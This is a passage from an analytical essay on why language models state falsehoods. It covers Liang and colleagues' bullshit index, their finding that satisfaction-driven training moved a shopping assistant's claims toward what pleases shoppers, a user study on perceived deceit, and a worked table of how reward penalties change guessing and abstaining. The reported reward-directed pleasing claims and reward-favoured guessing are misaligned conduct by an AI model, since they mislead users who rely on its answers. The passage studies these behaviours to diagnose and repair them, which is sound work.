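where r is the correlation between the probability a model gives to each statement and whether it claims that the statement is true. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 90%, 90%, 10% and 10% to four statements. If it claims that the first two are true and the others false, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it claims that the first and third are true, r is 0 and the index is 1. A model that always claims the opposite of what it believes has an r of −1, so its index is also 0. Liang and colleagues regard that as lying, which still depends on the truth as the model sees it.

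The index separates sincere mistakes from claims a model makes regardless of its beliefs, which is close to the difference between a competence failure and a reward-directed bias. But it depends on an accurate estimate of those beliefs. If post-training distorts the probabilities that a model gives to multiple-choice answers, the index can rise even though the model's claims still reflect what it has learned.

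Frankfurt's full definition includes an aim, so Liang and colleagues also need an account of intent. They define a model's "effective intent" as the outcomes it prioritizes and its "effective belief" as how it represents reality internally. They contrast this with a definition by Bergstrom and Ogbunu, who look to the designers' intent and deny that AI has beliefs in any meaningful sense.

A habit selected by reward is enough to count as effective intent. Liang and colleagues write that training for user satisfaction drives "deception". Their results show that the assistant's claims moved toward what pleases shoppers, but not that the model represented what a shopper would come to believe and aimed to produce that belief.

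Users may still get an impression of deceit. Müller and colleagues had 193 people try to provoke hallucinations in chatbots and then rate the answers on a scale from −1 to 1. The average rating was 0.34 for factual accuracy but only 0.09 for presentation that doesn't deceive. These ratings describe how the answers came across, and a confident tone could produce them without any intent to deceive.

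### What each diagnosis would have a developer change

A competence failure calls for more knowledge or better self-assessment, a reward-directed bias for different rewards, and a specification flaw for different scoring, including in benchmarks. An example shows how much these repairs depend on each other. Take again a model that knows 60 of 100 answers and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. Assume that it always follows the policy with the highest expected score.

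| Reward and abilities | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward, can't tell which answers it knows | 64 | 36 | 0 |
| The same, but it learns 20 more answers | 82 | 18 | 0 |
| Binary reward, can tell which answers it knows | 64 | 36 | 0 |
| Penalty of 1, can't tell which answers it knows | 64 | 36 | 0 |
| Penalty of 3, can't tell which answers it knows | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Penalty of 1, can tell which answers it knows | 60 | 0 | 40 |

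More knowledge halves the number of false answers here, and a search engine could have a similar effect. But some birthdays are not public, so neither can eliminate false answers entirely. Self-assessment alone has no effect while the reward still favors guessing.

A penalty for wrong answers can, on its own, either change nothing or stop the model from answering at all. A model that can't tell its good answers from its bad ones has to treat every question as having the same 64% chance of success. That is above the 50% threshold for a penalty of 1, so the model keeps answering everything. It is below the 75% threshold for a penalty of 3, so the model answers nothing. Only a penalty combined with self-assessment removes the false answers and keeps the 60 that the model knows.

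Real models fall between these extremes. Their signs of ignorance are better than chance, so a new reward can reduce false answers without making the model decline every question. Because those signs are imperfect, the model also withholds some correct answers.

The Codex test gives a rough idea of how much work the repair will take. If a different prompt makes a model abstain on the right questions, a developer can add a sentence to the hidden instructions. If the model has the ability but no prompt brings it out, a short round of training may be enough. If the model has no signal that it doesn't know, the developer has to give it one or connect it to a source that contains the fact. The computability proofs suggest that some errors are unavoidable for a system that must always answer, and Müller and colleagues conclude that the practical goal in that case is to manage and disclose them.

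The table has no row for changing a benchmark, because that change has an effect only by influencing which model the developer chooses. The cautious model in the last row scores lower than the original on accuracy alone, but much higher once the benchmark deducts a point for each wrong answer.
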